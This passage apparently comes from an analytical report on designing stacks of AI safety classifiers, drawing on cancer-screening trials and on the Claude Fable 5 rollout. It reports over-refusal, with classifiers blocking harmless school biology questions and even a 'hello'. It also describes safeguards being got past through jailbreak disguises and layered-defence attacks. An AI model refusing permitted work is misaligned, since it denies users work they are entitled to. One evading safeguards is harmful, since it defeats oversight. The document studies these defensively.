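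However, the broad test in this calculation is better at detecting cancer as well as wider in coverage. Its curves would be 2.91 standard deviations apart, so at an 11% false positive rate it would find about 95% of the cancers, more than the narrow tests do at that rate. Ten narrow tests built with the broad test's technology might be much more competitive.

Real scores may not follow bell curves either. Aggressive tumours tend to release more DNA into the blood, so some cancers may score far above any reasonable threshold while others are barely detectable. In that case, a stricter threshold would reduce recall less than the table suggests.

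### What did the NHS-Galleri trial find?

The NHS-Galleri trial has since tried the real broad test. It enrolled about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 and tested the blood of a randomly chosen half at up to three yearly visits. The table compares the model's assumptions with the figures in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. The model has ten main cancer types and the trial has twelve, and the lists differ slightly.

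| | Model | Trial, first year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, main cancer types | 63% | 63.4% | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| Recall, all cancers | not modelled | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Precision | 38% | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |

The false positive rate remained low, but recall matched the model only in the first year, when the test could find cancers that had built up unnoticed. The later years are a better guide to a permanent programme. At 50% recall, the model's broad test would find about 237 cancers instead of 298.

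The trial had higher precision than the model, despite lower recall, because it counted every type of cancer. About 1.6% of participants received a cancer diagnosis within a year of their first test, while 0.47% of people in the model had a cancer left to find. The main statistical advantage of a broad test is that it has only one false positive rate, while its base rate combines those of everything it looks for.

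However, its recall varied widely between cancers. Over the three years, the test detected 32 of 36 liver and bile duct cancers but only 4 of 157 melanomas. Its overall recall of 30.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects either.

The trial's main question was whether testing would reduce the number of cancers diagnosed late, at stage III or IV. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, found that it didn't. For the twelve main cancer types, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had a late-stage diagnosis, a rate ratio of 1.03 with a plausible range from 0.92 to 1.14. The researchers had projected a reduction of about 20% when they planned the trial. A model described by Neal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test*, had suggested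 that yearly testing could halve late-stage cancer.

The test may still have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, since stage IV diagnoses fell from 394 to 341 while stage III diagnoses rose from 287 to 360. Sasieni and colleagues, whose trial GRAIL also funded, plan a longer follow-up to check this. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, quotes an editorial published with the results, whose answer on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an unambiguous "no".

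Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration were more favourable the same month. They voted 10 to 0 that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, as Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports. The agency doesn't have to follow their advice.

Nobody in the trial took ten separate blood tests, so the trial can't show whether one broad test is better than many narrow ones. It does show that a test can meet its target for false alarms, and be correct for half of the people it flags, without achieving the purpose of the screening.

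### Why text differs from blood

Each added cancer test, such as one for pancreatic cancer, gives the whole population another chance of a false alarm. A biology classifier, by contrast, is unlikely to flag a question about tax law, so the factor of 8.5 in the cancer model is a poor guide to classifiers.

Suppose there are five risky topics, each making up 2% of harmless traffic, and a narrow classifier for each. If every classifier wrongly flags 10% of the requests on its own topic and nothing else, each has an overall false positive rate of 0.2%, and the five together block 1% of harmless requests. A single broad classifier that wrongly flags 10% of the requests on each topic also blocks 1%, so in this example using five narrow classifiers doesn't block any more harmless requests than using one broad one.

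Five narrow classifiers block more harmless requests than one broad classifier if they also make occasional mistakes on unrelated text. If each narrow classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the requests outside its topic, and those errors are independent, the five together block about 3.4% of harmless requests. A broad classifier with the same 0.5% rate on text outside all five topics blocks about 1.5%. A developer should therefore measure how often each classifier flags text unrelated to its topic before worrying about the number of classifiers.

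Medical screening also depends on people turning up. Neal and colleagues cite evidence that only a third of English women aged 60 to 65 take part in all three cancer screening programmes open to them, which is an argument for a single blood test. A broad classifier doesn't have this advantage, because software can run every narrow classifier on every request.

### One call or one call per policy?

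With language models, the choice is often about how to write the prompt. A developer can put every policy into a single prompt and call the model once, or send the same text several times with a different policy each time. The second arrangement is a partitioned stack, even if every call goes to the same model.

*Output guardrails* (2024) records how the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, reasoned about this question. Testers who tried to make the chatbot misbehave had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the main prompt, so it decided to check each answer after the model had written it. The team considered three designs for this check.

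| Design | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| One call per guardrail | Transparent and flexible, and each check could use a different model | More tokens, higher cost, longer delays, and more calls counted against the provider's limits |
| One call with a combined prompt | Cheaper and faster, with fewer calls | Less transparent, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A model trained for the task | Accurate, with tailored responses | Needs a large training set and retraining, and costs more to run |

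The team chose the single call, using GPT-4o. It had a deadline for a live pilot, and its tests of the combined prompt had shown good accuracy at a lower cost. The record has no error rates for either arrangement, so it is better evidence of the team's engineering priorities than of which arrangement makes fewer mistakes. The team also dropped its work on training a model, and noted that this left it without an evidence-based comparison.

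Checking several policies in one call takes fewer tokens than checking each separately, because every separate call has to process the whole answer and its context again. If the answer and context come to 1,000 tokens and each of five policies takes 300, five separate calls process 6,500 tokens and one combined call processes 2,500. If the answer and context come to 10,000 tokens, the totals are 51,500 and 11,500. A developer can avoid most of the extra delay by making the five calls at the same time, but they still process the same number of tokens.

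In the pilot, a failed check would produce a single general message, although the team had considered telling the user which guardrail the answer had failed. The team planned to watch the false positive rate closely and was willing to accept some misses, because only a closed group would be using the chatbot. It left the order and hierarchy of the guardrails to investigate later, and later tests of other models suggest that order can matter a good deal.

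Google designed its ShieldGemma guards, released in 2024, to check one policy at a time. The developer supplies a policy and a text, asks whether the text breaks the policy, and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as a score. Checking four harms takes four runs but gives four scores, each of which can have its own threshold. Meta's Llama Guard instead lists all its categories in one prompt.

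A guard that checks one policy at a time may still fail to apply an unfamiliar one. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on PolicyGuardBench, the web-agent benchmark described earlier, which pairs each recording with one rule. ShieldGemma's F1 score was 34.7%, below the roughly 60% it would get by flagging every recording. GPT-4o scored 87.8%.

### Can one model apply many policies at once?

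In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models that read a policy supplied by the developer and label content under it, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). OpenAI tested them with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy were right. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, both models scored higher on this "multi-policy accuracy" than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, and than the open models they were built from.

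Multi-policy accuracy requires every label on a text to be right, so it doesn't translate easily into the error rates that a developer needs. A model that is 95% accurate on each of ten policies, with independent errors, gets all ten labels right only 60% of the time, the same score as a model that is perfect on nine policies and 60% accurate on the tenth. The measure treats misses and false alarms alike. It also counts a harmful text flagged under the wrong policy as a failure, although the any-flag rule would have blocked it. Every model in the comparison received its policies together, so the results show which model handles a combined prompt best but don't test whether separate prompts would work better.

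TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledged two limits of the reasoning models. Classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better than them on some complex risks, and the reasoning models may need too much time and computing power to run on all traffic.

#### Removing and shuffling the policies

A guard could score well on such tests by recognising text that looks harmful, with little use of the policies. Li and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They took texts that broke a single rule in a list and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". On another dataset, they rearranged the list without changing its content, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

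| Guard | Verdict became "safe" after removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | not tested | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard is the only one of these models built to apply a user's own policies, and it was the worst at detecting that a rule had been removed. Li and colleagues conclude that its training had eroded an ability that ordinary language models retain. It may have learned what violations usually look like, which is enough to score well on a test where the relevant rule is always in the list. Deleting the entire list made the models label nearly everything safe, so they did use the policies, though not always correctly.

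The removal figures would be easier to interpret alongside each guard's recall on the same texts. A guard that missed a violation has no unsafe verdict to change, so a difference between two guards may partly reflect how many violations each one caught. Li and colleagues were also introducing a competing guard, LPG, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the existing ones. Still, neither concern easily explains the drop of 7.4 percentage points from rearranging a list.

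The removal test resembles an ordinary policy change. Suppose a developer deletes a medical chatbot's rule against giving advice about doses. If the broad guard keeps blocking such advice, the policy file no longer describes what the system does. With one call per policy, the developer stops making the call for that rule, which also ends its false alarms. Another policy's check might still flag the text, but the order of the policies can't matter, because no prompt contains more than one.

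LPG was trained to avoid this weakness. Its training data never repeated the same list of policies, and it has to name the rule that a text breaks. It reached 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, but it had trained on part of that dataset. On a version of another benchmark, DynaBench, with policy lists reordered and some rules deleted, its accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. DynaBench examples have 13.8 policies on average and as many as 91.

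All these guards have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the best current models are far more capable. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B better at following a deletion and less sensitive to order, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. Reasoning also made the model 35 times slower in these tests, averaging 8.4 seconds per text instead of 0.24.

### The case for each design

A broad classifier's clearest advantage is that it can assess a request as a whole. It can learn that a combination of subjects is dangerous, as in the waterworks request that both the cybersecurity and chemical classifiers missed. It also ends arguments about which team is responsible for such a request.

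A broad classifier also has only one threshold, so the developer can set the false positive rate of the whole system directly, without estimating how much several classifiers' errors overlap. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of any harm, and all harms are equally bad, a single threshold catches as many harmful cases as possible for a given number of false alarms. This follows from the same reasoning as the likelihood-ratio rule.

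However, some harms are worse than others, and a single threshold can hide differences in recall between them. Suppose 100 harmful requests include 90 about hacking and 10 about biological weapons. A broad classifier with 95% recall on hacking and 20% on biology catches 87.5 of the 100 on average. Two narrow classifiers with 80% recall each catch 80. The broad classifier catches more overall but misses eight of the ten biology requests, while the narrow biology classifier misses two. As in the melanoma problem, one category is neglected, but here it might be the one that matters most.

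Narrow classifiers are easier to change, since a provider can retrain one, or relax it for vetted users, without changing the others. Retraining a broad classifier to allow more biology questions could change its results on any risk, so the developer would have to test every risk again. Each flag from a narrow classifier can also be traced to the check that raised it, which helps when someone investigates a complaint. A broad classifier can label a flag with a category too, but the removal test gives some reason to doubt that the named rule caused the flag.

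The effect on robustness is less obvious. A disguise that fools the broad classifier may work for every risk, while one that fools a narrow hacking classifier might not fool the biology one. But an attacker who only wants help with hacking has to fool just one classifier under either design.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a single model that returns a separate score for each risk, as GLiGuard does with its 14 types of harm. Each score can have its own threshold, so the developer can be stricter about biology than about spam. The model still needs only one run and can use the whole request. Retraining is still a problem because all the scores come from the same model. Galleri does something similar to a lesser extent. It has one false positive rate, but it also predicts where in the body the cancer started, and its first choice was right for 87% of the people whose cancers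 it detected.

### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

The most important thing to hold fixed in this comparison is the false positive rate of the whole system. If a broad classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests, ten narrow ones with little overlap between their false alarms should block about 0.1% each. If each blocked 1%, the stack would block nearly 10% and look wasteful. Comparing the broad classifier with only one of the narrow ones would make the stack look better than it is. Madhavan and colleagues held the cancers and the population fixed but let the number of false alarms differ by a factor of 188.

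A fair comparison should test both designs on the same requests and risks, and give them the same training data and computing budget, which can be awkward to arrange. Ten calls to a small model use roughly as much compute as one call to a model ten times the size, so it may be fairer to compare ten small calls with one large one. A researcher who only wants to know whether combining policies hurts performance should use the same model for both designs. A developer deciding what to build should keep the budget fixed and let the models differ.

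One experiment would use a model that reads policies from its prompt, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The model would classify each text once with all ten policies, then ten times with one policy each. The experiment would compare recall separately for each risk and for requests on the borders between risks. The two setups will probably start with different false positive rates, which need to match for a fair comparison, but a yes/no verdict has no threshold to adjust. Running each prompt several times and counting the "unsafe" answers would give a rough score on which to set a threshold.

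The comparison should also include a policy change, since much of the case for narrow classifiers is that they are easier to maintain. After measuring both designs, the researcher could rewrite one of the ten policies and run the same texts again. Any verdict that changes on a text unrelated to that policy is a side effect. Separate calls to an unchanged model should produce almost no side effects, apart from random variation between runs. The number of side effects from the combined prompt would measure how much retesting each edit requires.

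## How should the allowance of false alarms be divided among risks?

A developer who has set a false positive rate for a whole stack of narrow classifiers must still decide how to divide the allowed false alarms among them. Suppose a service runs five classifiers and can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, or 1,000 in a million. Each classifier needs a threshold, and lowering any threshold uses up some of the 1,000.

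### Equal shares

The simplest method is to give each classifier a fifth of the total, or 0.02%. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction and use it to limit the chance that even one of many hypothesis tests comes out positive by luck. It relies on the union bound, so the total can't exceed 0.1% however the false alarms overlap.

The Šidák correction assumes independent errors instead. For *n* classifiers and a total of *F*, it sets each single rate at:

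*f* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*n*)

With five classifiers and a total of 0.1%, the Šidák correction allows each classifier a false alarm rate of 0.020008%, compared with 0.02% under Bonferroni. The difference is one more false alarm per classifier in about 12.5 million harmless requests, which users would not notice. Even at a total of 10%, the two corrections give 2.09% and 2%. Each classifier's allowance can grow much more if the classifiers tend to flag the same harmless requests. If all five always did, each could have a rate of 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to measure the stack's total false alarm rate on harmless traffic and loosen the thresholds if some of the allowance is left.

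Equal shares also don't account for what the developer gains by accepting the false alarms. Anthropic's cascade for weapons help would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which is two and a half times one risk's equal share of this allowance. Neither correction can be used to judge whether that would be a good use of the allowance.

### Why not control the share of flags that are wrong?

Statisticians often prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are wrong. For a stack, this is roughly one minus precision. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks results from most to least suspicious and applies a looser limit further down the list. In a batch of 10,000 requests with a 10% target, the top request meets its limit if at most 0.001% of harmless requests would score as high, and the 50th meets its limit if at most 0.05% would. The procedure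 finds the lowest-ranked request that meets its limit, then flags it and everything above it.

A false discovery rate target limits the share of flags that are wrong, but not the number of harmless users the stack interrupts. If the stack correctly flags 90 requests in a million, a 10% target allows 10 false alarms. If an attack raises the correct flags to 900, the same target allows 100, so more harmless users can be interrupted even though their own behavior hasn't changed. If one target covers all the risks together, 9,000 correct spam flags would allow 1,000 false alarms, which could all fall on biologists. A false discovery rate target suits decisions that depend on trusting a flag, such as banning an account. The allowance in this section limits the share of harmless requests that the service wrongly flags.

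### Spending the allowance where it prevents the most harm

Suppose a risk makes up a share *b* of all traffic, and each harmful request that gets through does an average amount of harm *s*, its severity. If the classifier for that risk has recall *r*, then across all the risks:

harm prevented per request = *s*₁*b*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*b*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*b*ₙ*r*ₙ

Recall rises as a classifier's false positive rate rises, but usually more and more slowly. The slope of this curve is the extra recall that a small increase in false alarms gives. If *s* × *b* × slope is larger for biology than for hacking, the developer can allow one more false alarm in biology and one fewer in hacking, and prevent more harm with the same total. Each such move flattens the biology curve and steepens the hacking curve. The moves stop helping when:

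*s*₁*b*₁ × slope₁ = *s*₂*b*₂ × slope₂ = … = *s*ₙ*b*ₙ × slopeₙ

A risk that can't reach the common value even at its strictest threshold gets no allowance. The rule assumes that false alarms rarely overlap, so their rates can be added. It is also related to likelihood-ratio fusion, because the slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of a request whose score equals that threshold.

Take two risks and an allowance of 1,000 false alarms per million requests. The million includes 100 harmful hacking requests and 10 harmful biology requests, and the classifiers catch these numbers on average (all invented):

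| False alarms allowed | Hacking requests caught, of 100 | Biology requests caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 72 | 5.5 |
| 750 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 7.2 |

Suppose one biology request does 20 units of harm and one hacking request does 1. Allowing 250 false alarms in biology prevents 80 units of harm (4 requests × 20 units), and allowing 250 in hacking prevents 60. Another 250 would prevent 30 more units in biology or 12 more in hacking, and a third 250 in biology would prevent 20 more. The best split of 1,000 false alarms is therefore 750 for biology and 250 for hacking, which prevents 190 units of harm, compared with 182 for an equal split.

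#### When nobody knows the severity

That answer depends on the severity ratio of 20. If the ratio is above about 86, the best split gives biology the entire allowance, and all 100 hacking requests go through. If it is between 4 and 12, an equal split is best. The next table shows the harm each split prevents, as a share of the best possible result, at three severity ratios.

| Biology / hacking false alarms | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 200 |
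|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1,000 | 95% | 43% | 6% |
| 250 / 750 | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| 500 / 500 | 97% | 96% | 81% |
| 750 / 250 | 85% | 100% | 94% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 17% | 76% | 100% |

A developer who can't estimate the ratio to within a factor of 100 still does reasonably well with a split of 750 and 250, which never falls below 85%. The equal split never falls below 81%. Giving the whole allowance to one risk can do terribly. Other recall curves would give other numbers, but as long as the curves flatten, the first few false alarms allowed for a neglected risk add a lot of recall.

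An error in the base rate has the same effect as an error in severity, because the rule uses only their product. With a ratio of 20, biology should get 250 false alarms if there is 1 harmful biology request in the million, and all 1,000 if there are 100. A developer can't work out the number of harmful requests from the flags alone, because it includes those the classifier missed. Months of traffic may contain no example of something as rare as a serious weapons programme.

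Published severity judgments are tentative too. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, objects that Anthropic's judgment rests largely on subjective evidence and that the company disclosed no independent evaluation.

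I don't expect anyone to solve the equation with inputs like these. It's more useful for finding bad splits, such as one where allowing 500 extra false alarms in a category catches almost nothing more. A developer who worries that one very high severity estimate will take up the whole allowance can also set a minimum recall for every risk and apply the rule to the rest of the allowance.

### How did the split on Claude Fable 5 change?

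Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, which launched on 9 June 2026, described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons requests, but Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said it was covering biology more broadly because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the underlying model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. Under the rule, both reasons raise *s* × *b* for biology, so biology deserves more of the allowance.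 A third, practical reason, described earlier, was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch.

Outside tests soon showed which subjects were flagged most. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions one at a time and counted the blocks.

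| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. School biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but the launch setting was meant to divert nearly all biology, so the four virology questions that got through are arguably the classifier's errors. None of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, but these were textbook questions, so the result doesn't contradict what Vals AI found on its own tests. Even a true block rate of 18% would produce no blocks in 15 questions about one time in twenty.

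Some complaints were harder to explain by policy. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that the input classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where he typed only "hello!". The article puts the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so a fault affecting even 1% of them would reach at least 180,000 people.

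#### A hidden classifier becomes visible

The system card listed a fourth classifier, for frontier AI development, which at launch acted without telling the user. Anthropic soon reversed this. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and raise very few false alarms. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the explanation, would have preferred the company to drop the category entirely.

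Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it was sorry for making the wrong tradeoff and that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding the flags had kept the number of false alarms down, but affected users couldn't know that a flag had changed their answer, so they couldn't report mistakes. A hidden false alarm is probably worse for a user than one with a notice, so counting them equally would make the hidden design look better than it is.

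#### More coding flags in July

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

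By Anthropic's account, those extra false alarms prevented little harm directly. In tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Severity should count only the harm that the model adds, so under the marginal rule this was a poor use of the allowance. But the rule doesn't count the classifier's effect on government decisions. If the new classifier helped get the export controls lifted, it helped restore access to the whole model for every user.

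Anthropic also gave a fuller reason for deliberately blocking a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which is that the margin protects against weak jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers a request's score by 0.1, a harmful request that would have scored 0.55 gets past a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the disguise only lets through requests that would have scored between 0.3 and 0.4, most of which are harmless. Anthropic says that the jailbreaks reported by then had obtained only this kind of borderline material.

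This complicates the marginal rule. On undisguised test requests, a wide margin seems to add false alarms but almost no recall. The same margin may catch much more on disguised requests, so a developer who expects attacks has to measure the slope on those.

#### Biology loosens in August, cybersecurity in September

Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier still diverted professional work in areas such as virology and molecular design, but now sent it to Opus 5. The company defended the broad launch setting by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the people most likely to attempt it know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

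It isn't entirely clear what the 85% measures. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks across its products, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about basic biology and medicine. If the August wording is right and the classifier still stops professional research, such research made up at most 15% of the earlier fallbacks. In that case, most of the biology allowance had been used on requests from students, patients and people reading their own lab results.

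Part of the 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions that Anthropic expected for users of Claude Code, its coding tool, came from a change of policy. The new policy allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source and attackers often don't. This is consistent with the marginal rule, because a larger share of requests about compiled programs is likely to be harmful and a flag there therefore prevents more harm. But the policy now permits some requests that used to be flagged correctly, so the 60% doesn't measure how much the classifier itself improved.

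By September, the ranking of risks by false positive rate had apparently changed. Anthropic says in its help pages that the rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, which leaves cybersecurity with the highest. This ranking depends on counting a flag on a biologist's ordinary research question as correct.

Nobody outside the company can check whether the new split is better. Anthropic's announcements don't give the original 5%'s division among the risks, the overlap between the classifiers' flags, or the biology classifier's recall before or after August. On cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful requests, meaning they flag essentially all of them. This suggests good coverage, but a saturated test can't measure the slope, because two thresholds that both catch everything get the same score even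 if one raises ten times as many false alarms.

### Making a false alarm cheaper

So far, every false alarm has counted the same. If the harm a false alarm does to the user, *c*, differs by category, the developer should equalise *s* × *b* × slope / *c* across categories instead. Halving *c* has the same effect on the split as doubling the severity, and may be easier.

#### Fallback to a weaker model

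When a classifier triggers a fallback, the user loses only the difference between two models' answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with fallbacks allowed, and 79.03% when every task that used a fallback counted as a failure. Fallbacks occurred on 23 of the 267 tasks. The two scores differ by 16 tasks, so the system still solved 16 of the 23 with a weaker model's help, whereas an outright block would have lost all 23. The comparison is rough because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

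In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that critics of the launch were comparing it with the wrong alternative. He thinks that without such broad classifiers, Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, and users would have had Opus all the time instead of in 5% of sessions. This argument is persuasive for a programmer who is rarely switched to Opus, but less so for a biologist, who got Opus for nearly everything either way, though was no worse off than before.

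The saving also depends on how people use the model. In the chat apps, the switch to a fallback is automatic. Developers who build on Anthropic's programming interface have to configure it, and until they do, a flagged request stops. In the exam-question test, flagged requests returned hard errors instead of fallbacks, and according to its report, one such error can halt a larger job in which several agents work together. Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any output if they are flagged for biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not if they are flagged for cybersecurity. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

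Fallback also lowers the benefit of a correct flag. Someone with a harmful request still gets an answer from the weaker model unless that model or its safeguards refuse, so the flag prevents only the extra harm the stronger model would have made possible. In the rule, *s* becomes the difference in harm between the two models, just as *c* becomes the difference in usefulness. Both differences can shrink as fallback models improve, and it's not obvious which shrinks faster. This may be why Anthropic uses different fallback models for biology and cybersecurity, though the company doesn't say so.

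#### Lifting one classifier for vetted users

The access programmes described earlier remove the most damaging false alarms, which are those that stop professionals from doing their jobs. The idea predates Fable. In a report on safeguards it introduced in May 2025, Anthropic describes exempting some users from the weapons classifiers that check the model's output. It first checked manually whether the users' organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security.

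In the two-risk example, suppose vetted biologists account for 250 of the 750 biology false alarms. If the developer lifts the classifier for them and allows 250 more false alarms on hacking instead, the stack catches 12 more hacking requests. But if one in ten harmful biology requests comes from a vetted account, perhaps a stolen one, the stack also loses 0.65 biology catches on average, which are equivalent to 13 hacking catches at a ratio of 20. The stack then prevents about as much harm as before, and the biologists can work. With better vetting, the programme would prevent more harm overall, but at a ratio of 200 even one bad account in it would do a lot of harm.

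Vetting takes time, and until it's done, false alarms do as much harm as before. At launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported the first participants, while other biology and chemistry researchers remained limited to Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says life scientists and security teams can now apply for access to the newest restricted model. OpenAI has a similar scheme, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers. But the programme is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so a student or an independent researcher would have trouble getting in.

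A milder version doesn't require an application. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic considers account trust signals to reduce false positives, though it doesn't list the signals. The marginal rule supports this in principle, since a lower base rate among trusted accounts justifies a higher threshold for them. But relying on trust signals also gives attackers a reason to build up a good record first, or to buy an account that already has one.

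## How should a whole stack be tested?

A developer who has divided a false-alarm allowance among several classifiers still has to check that the whole stack stays within it. Separate scores for each classifier don't show how much their errors overlap, and the joint miss rate and the total number of false alarms both depend on that overlap.

To measure the overlap, the developer runs every classifier on every item in a single test, including items from the other classifiers' categories, and records which classifiers flagged each one. In a cascade, the second stage normally runs only on escalated traffic, but in the test it should run on everything. Otherwise the developer can't tell how many of the first stage's misses the second stage would have caught.

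### A test of three classifiers

In an invented example, classifiers A and B in a stack screen for hacking and C screens for dangerous biology. The test set has 200 harmful hacking requests, 200 harmful biology requests and 10,000 harmless requests.

| Flagged by | Hacking | Biology | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 16 | 24 | 9,840 |
| A only | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| B only | 4 | 6 | 60 |
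| C only | 2 | 150 | 40 |
| A and B | 150 | 0 | 25 |
| A and C | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B and C | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Adding up the rows gives each classifier's flag rate on each category. The last row is the rate expected from the separate scores if the errors were independent.

| | Hacking | Biology | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 5% | 0.55% |
| B | 80% | 9% | 0.95% |
| C | 5% | 84% | 0.55% |
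| Whole stack, measured | 92% | 88% | 1.60% |
| Whole stack, if independent | 97.9% | 86.2% | 2.04% |

The independence formula overstates recall on hacking, because A and B miss many of the same requests. It slightly understates recall on biology, because A and B are more likely to flag the biology requests that C misses than the ones C catches.

The developer uses the same records to measure what each classifier adds, removing one classifier at a time and counting the catches and false alarms that disappear.

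| Removed | Hacking catches lost | Biology catches lost | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 150 | 40 |
| A and B | 174 | 8 | 105 |

B has 80% recall on hacking, but removing it makes the stack miss only 4 more of the 200 hacking requests, because A catches nearly all of those that B catches. B adds more in biology, which a test limited to hacking requests would not show.

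Harmful requests make up a far larger share of the test set than of live traffic, so these counts need to be converted to live rates. If 1 live request in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful requests are split evenly between the two risks, B adds 2.5 catches and about 6,000 false alarms per million requests. A developer might reasonably drop B or raise its threshold.

Removing classifiers only one at a time can hide how much a redundant pair catches. The stack misses 20 more hacking requests without A, 4 more without B, and 174 more without both. A developer who drops one of them should therefore redo the table before deciding whether to drop the other.

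### When one safeguard changes what the next one reads

Recorded flags are enough to work out what any combination of classifiers would flag, as long as each classifier only reads the text, but some safeguards also change the text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Five could block a prompt. One added an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and one replaced the prompt with several slightly altered copies and took a majority vote.

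Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the system 100 harmless prompts. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that were never refused in the individual tests. They attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that affect how the model answers. A stack made only of classifiers shouldn't have this problem, but a developer who adds other kinds of safeguards has to test the assembled system too.

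Testing the safeguards separately also made the stack look better at stopping attacks than it was. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the harmful tasks succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. They left out a seventh safeguard, a strong guard model that blocked so much that it hid any differences among the rest.

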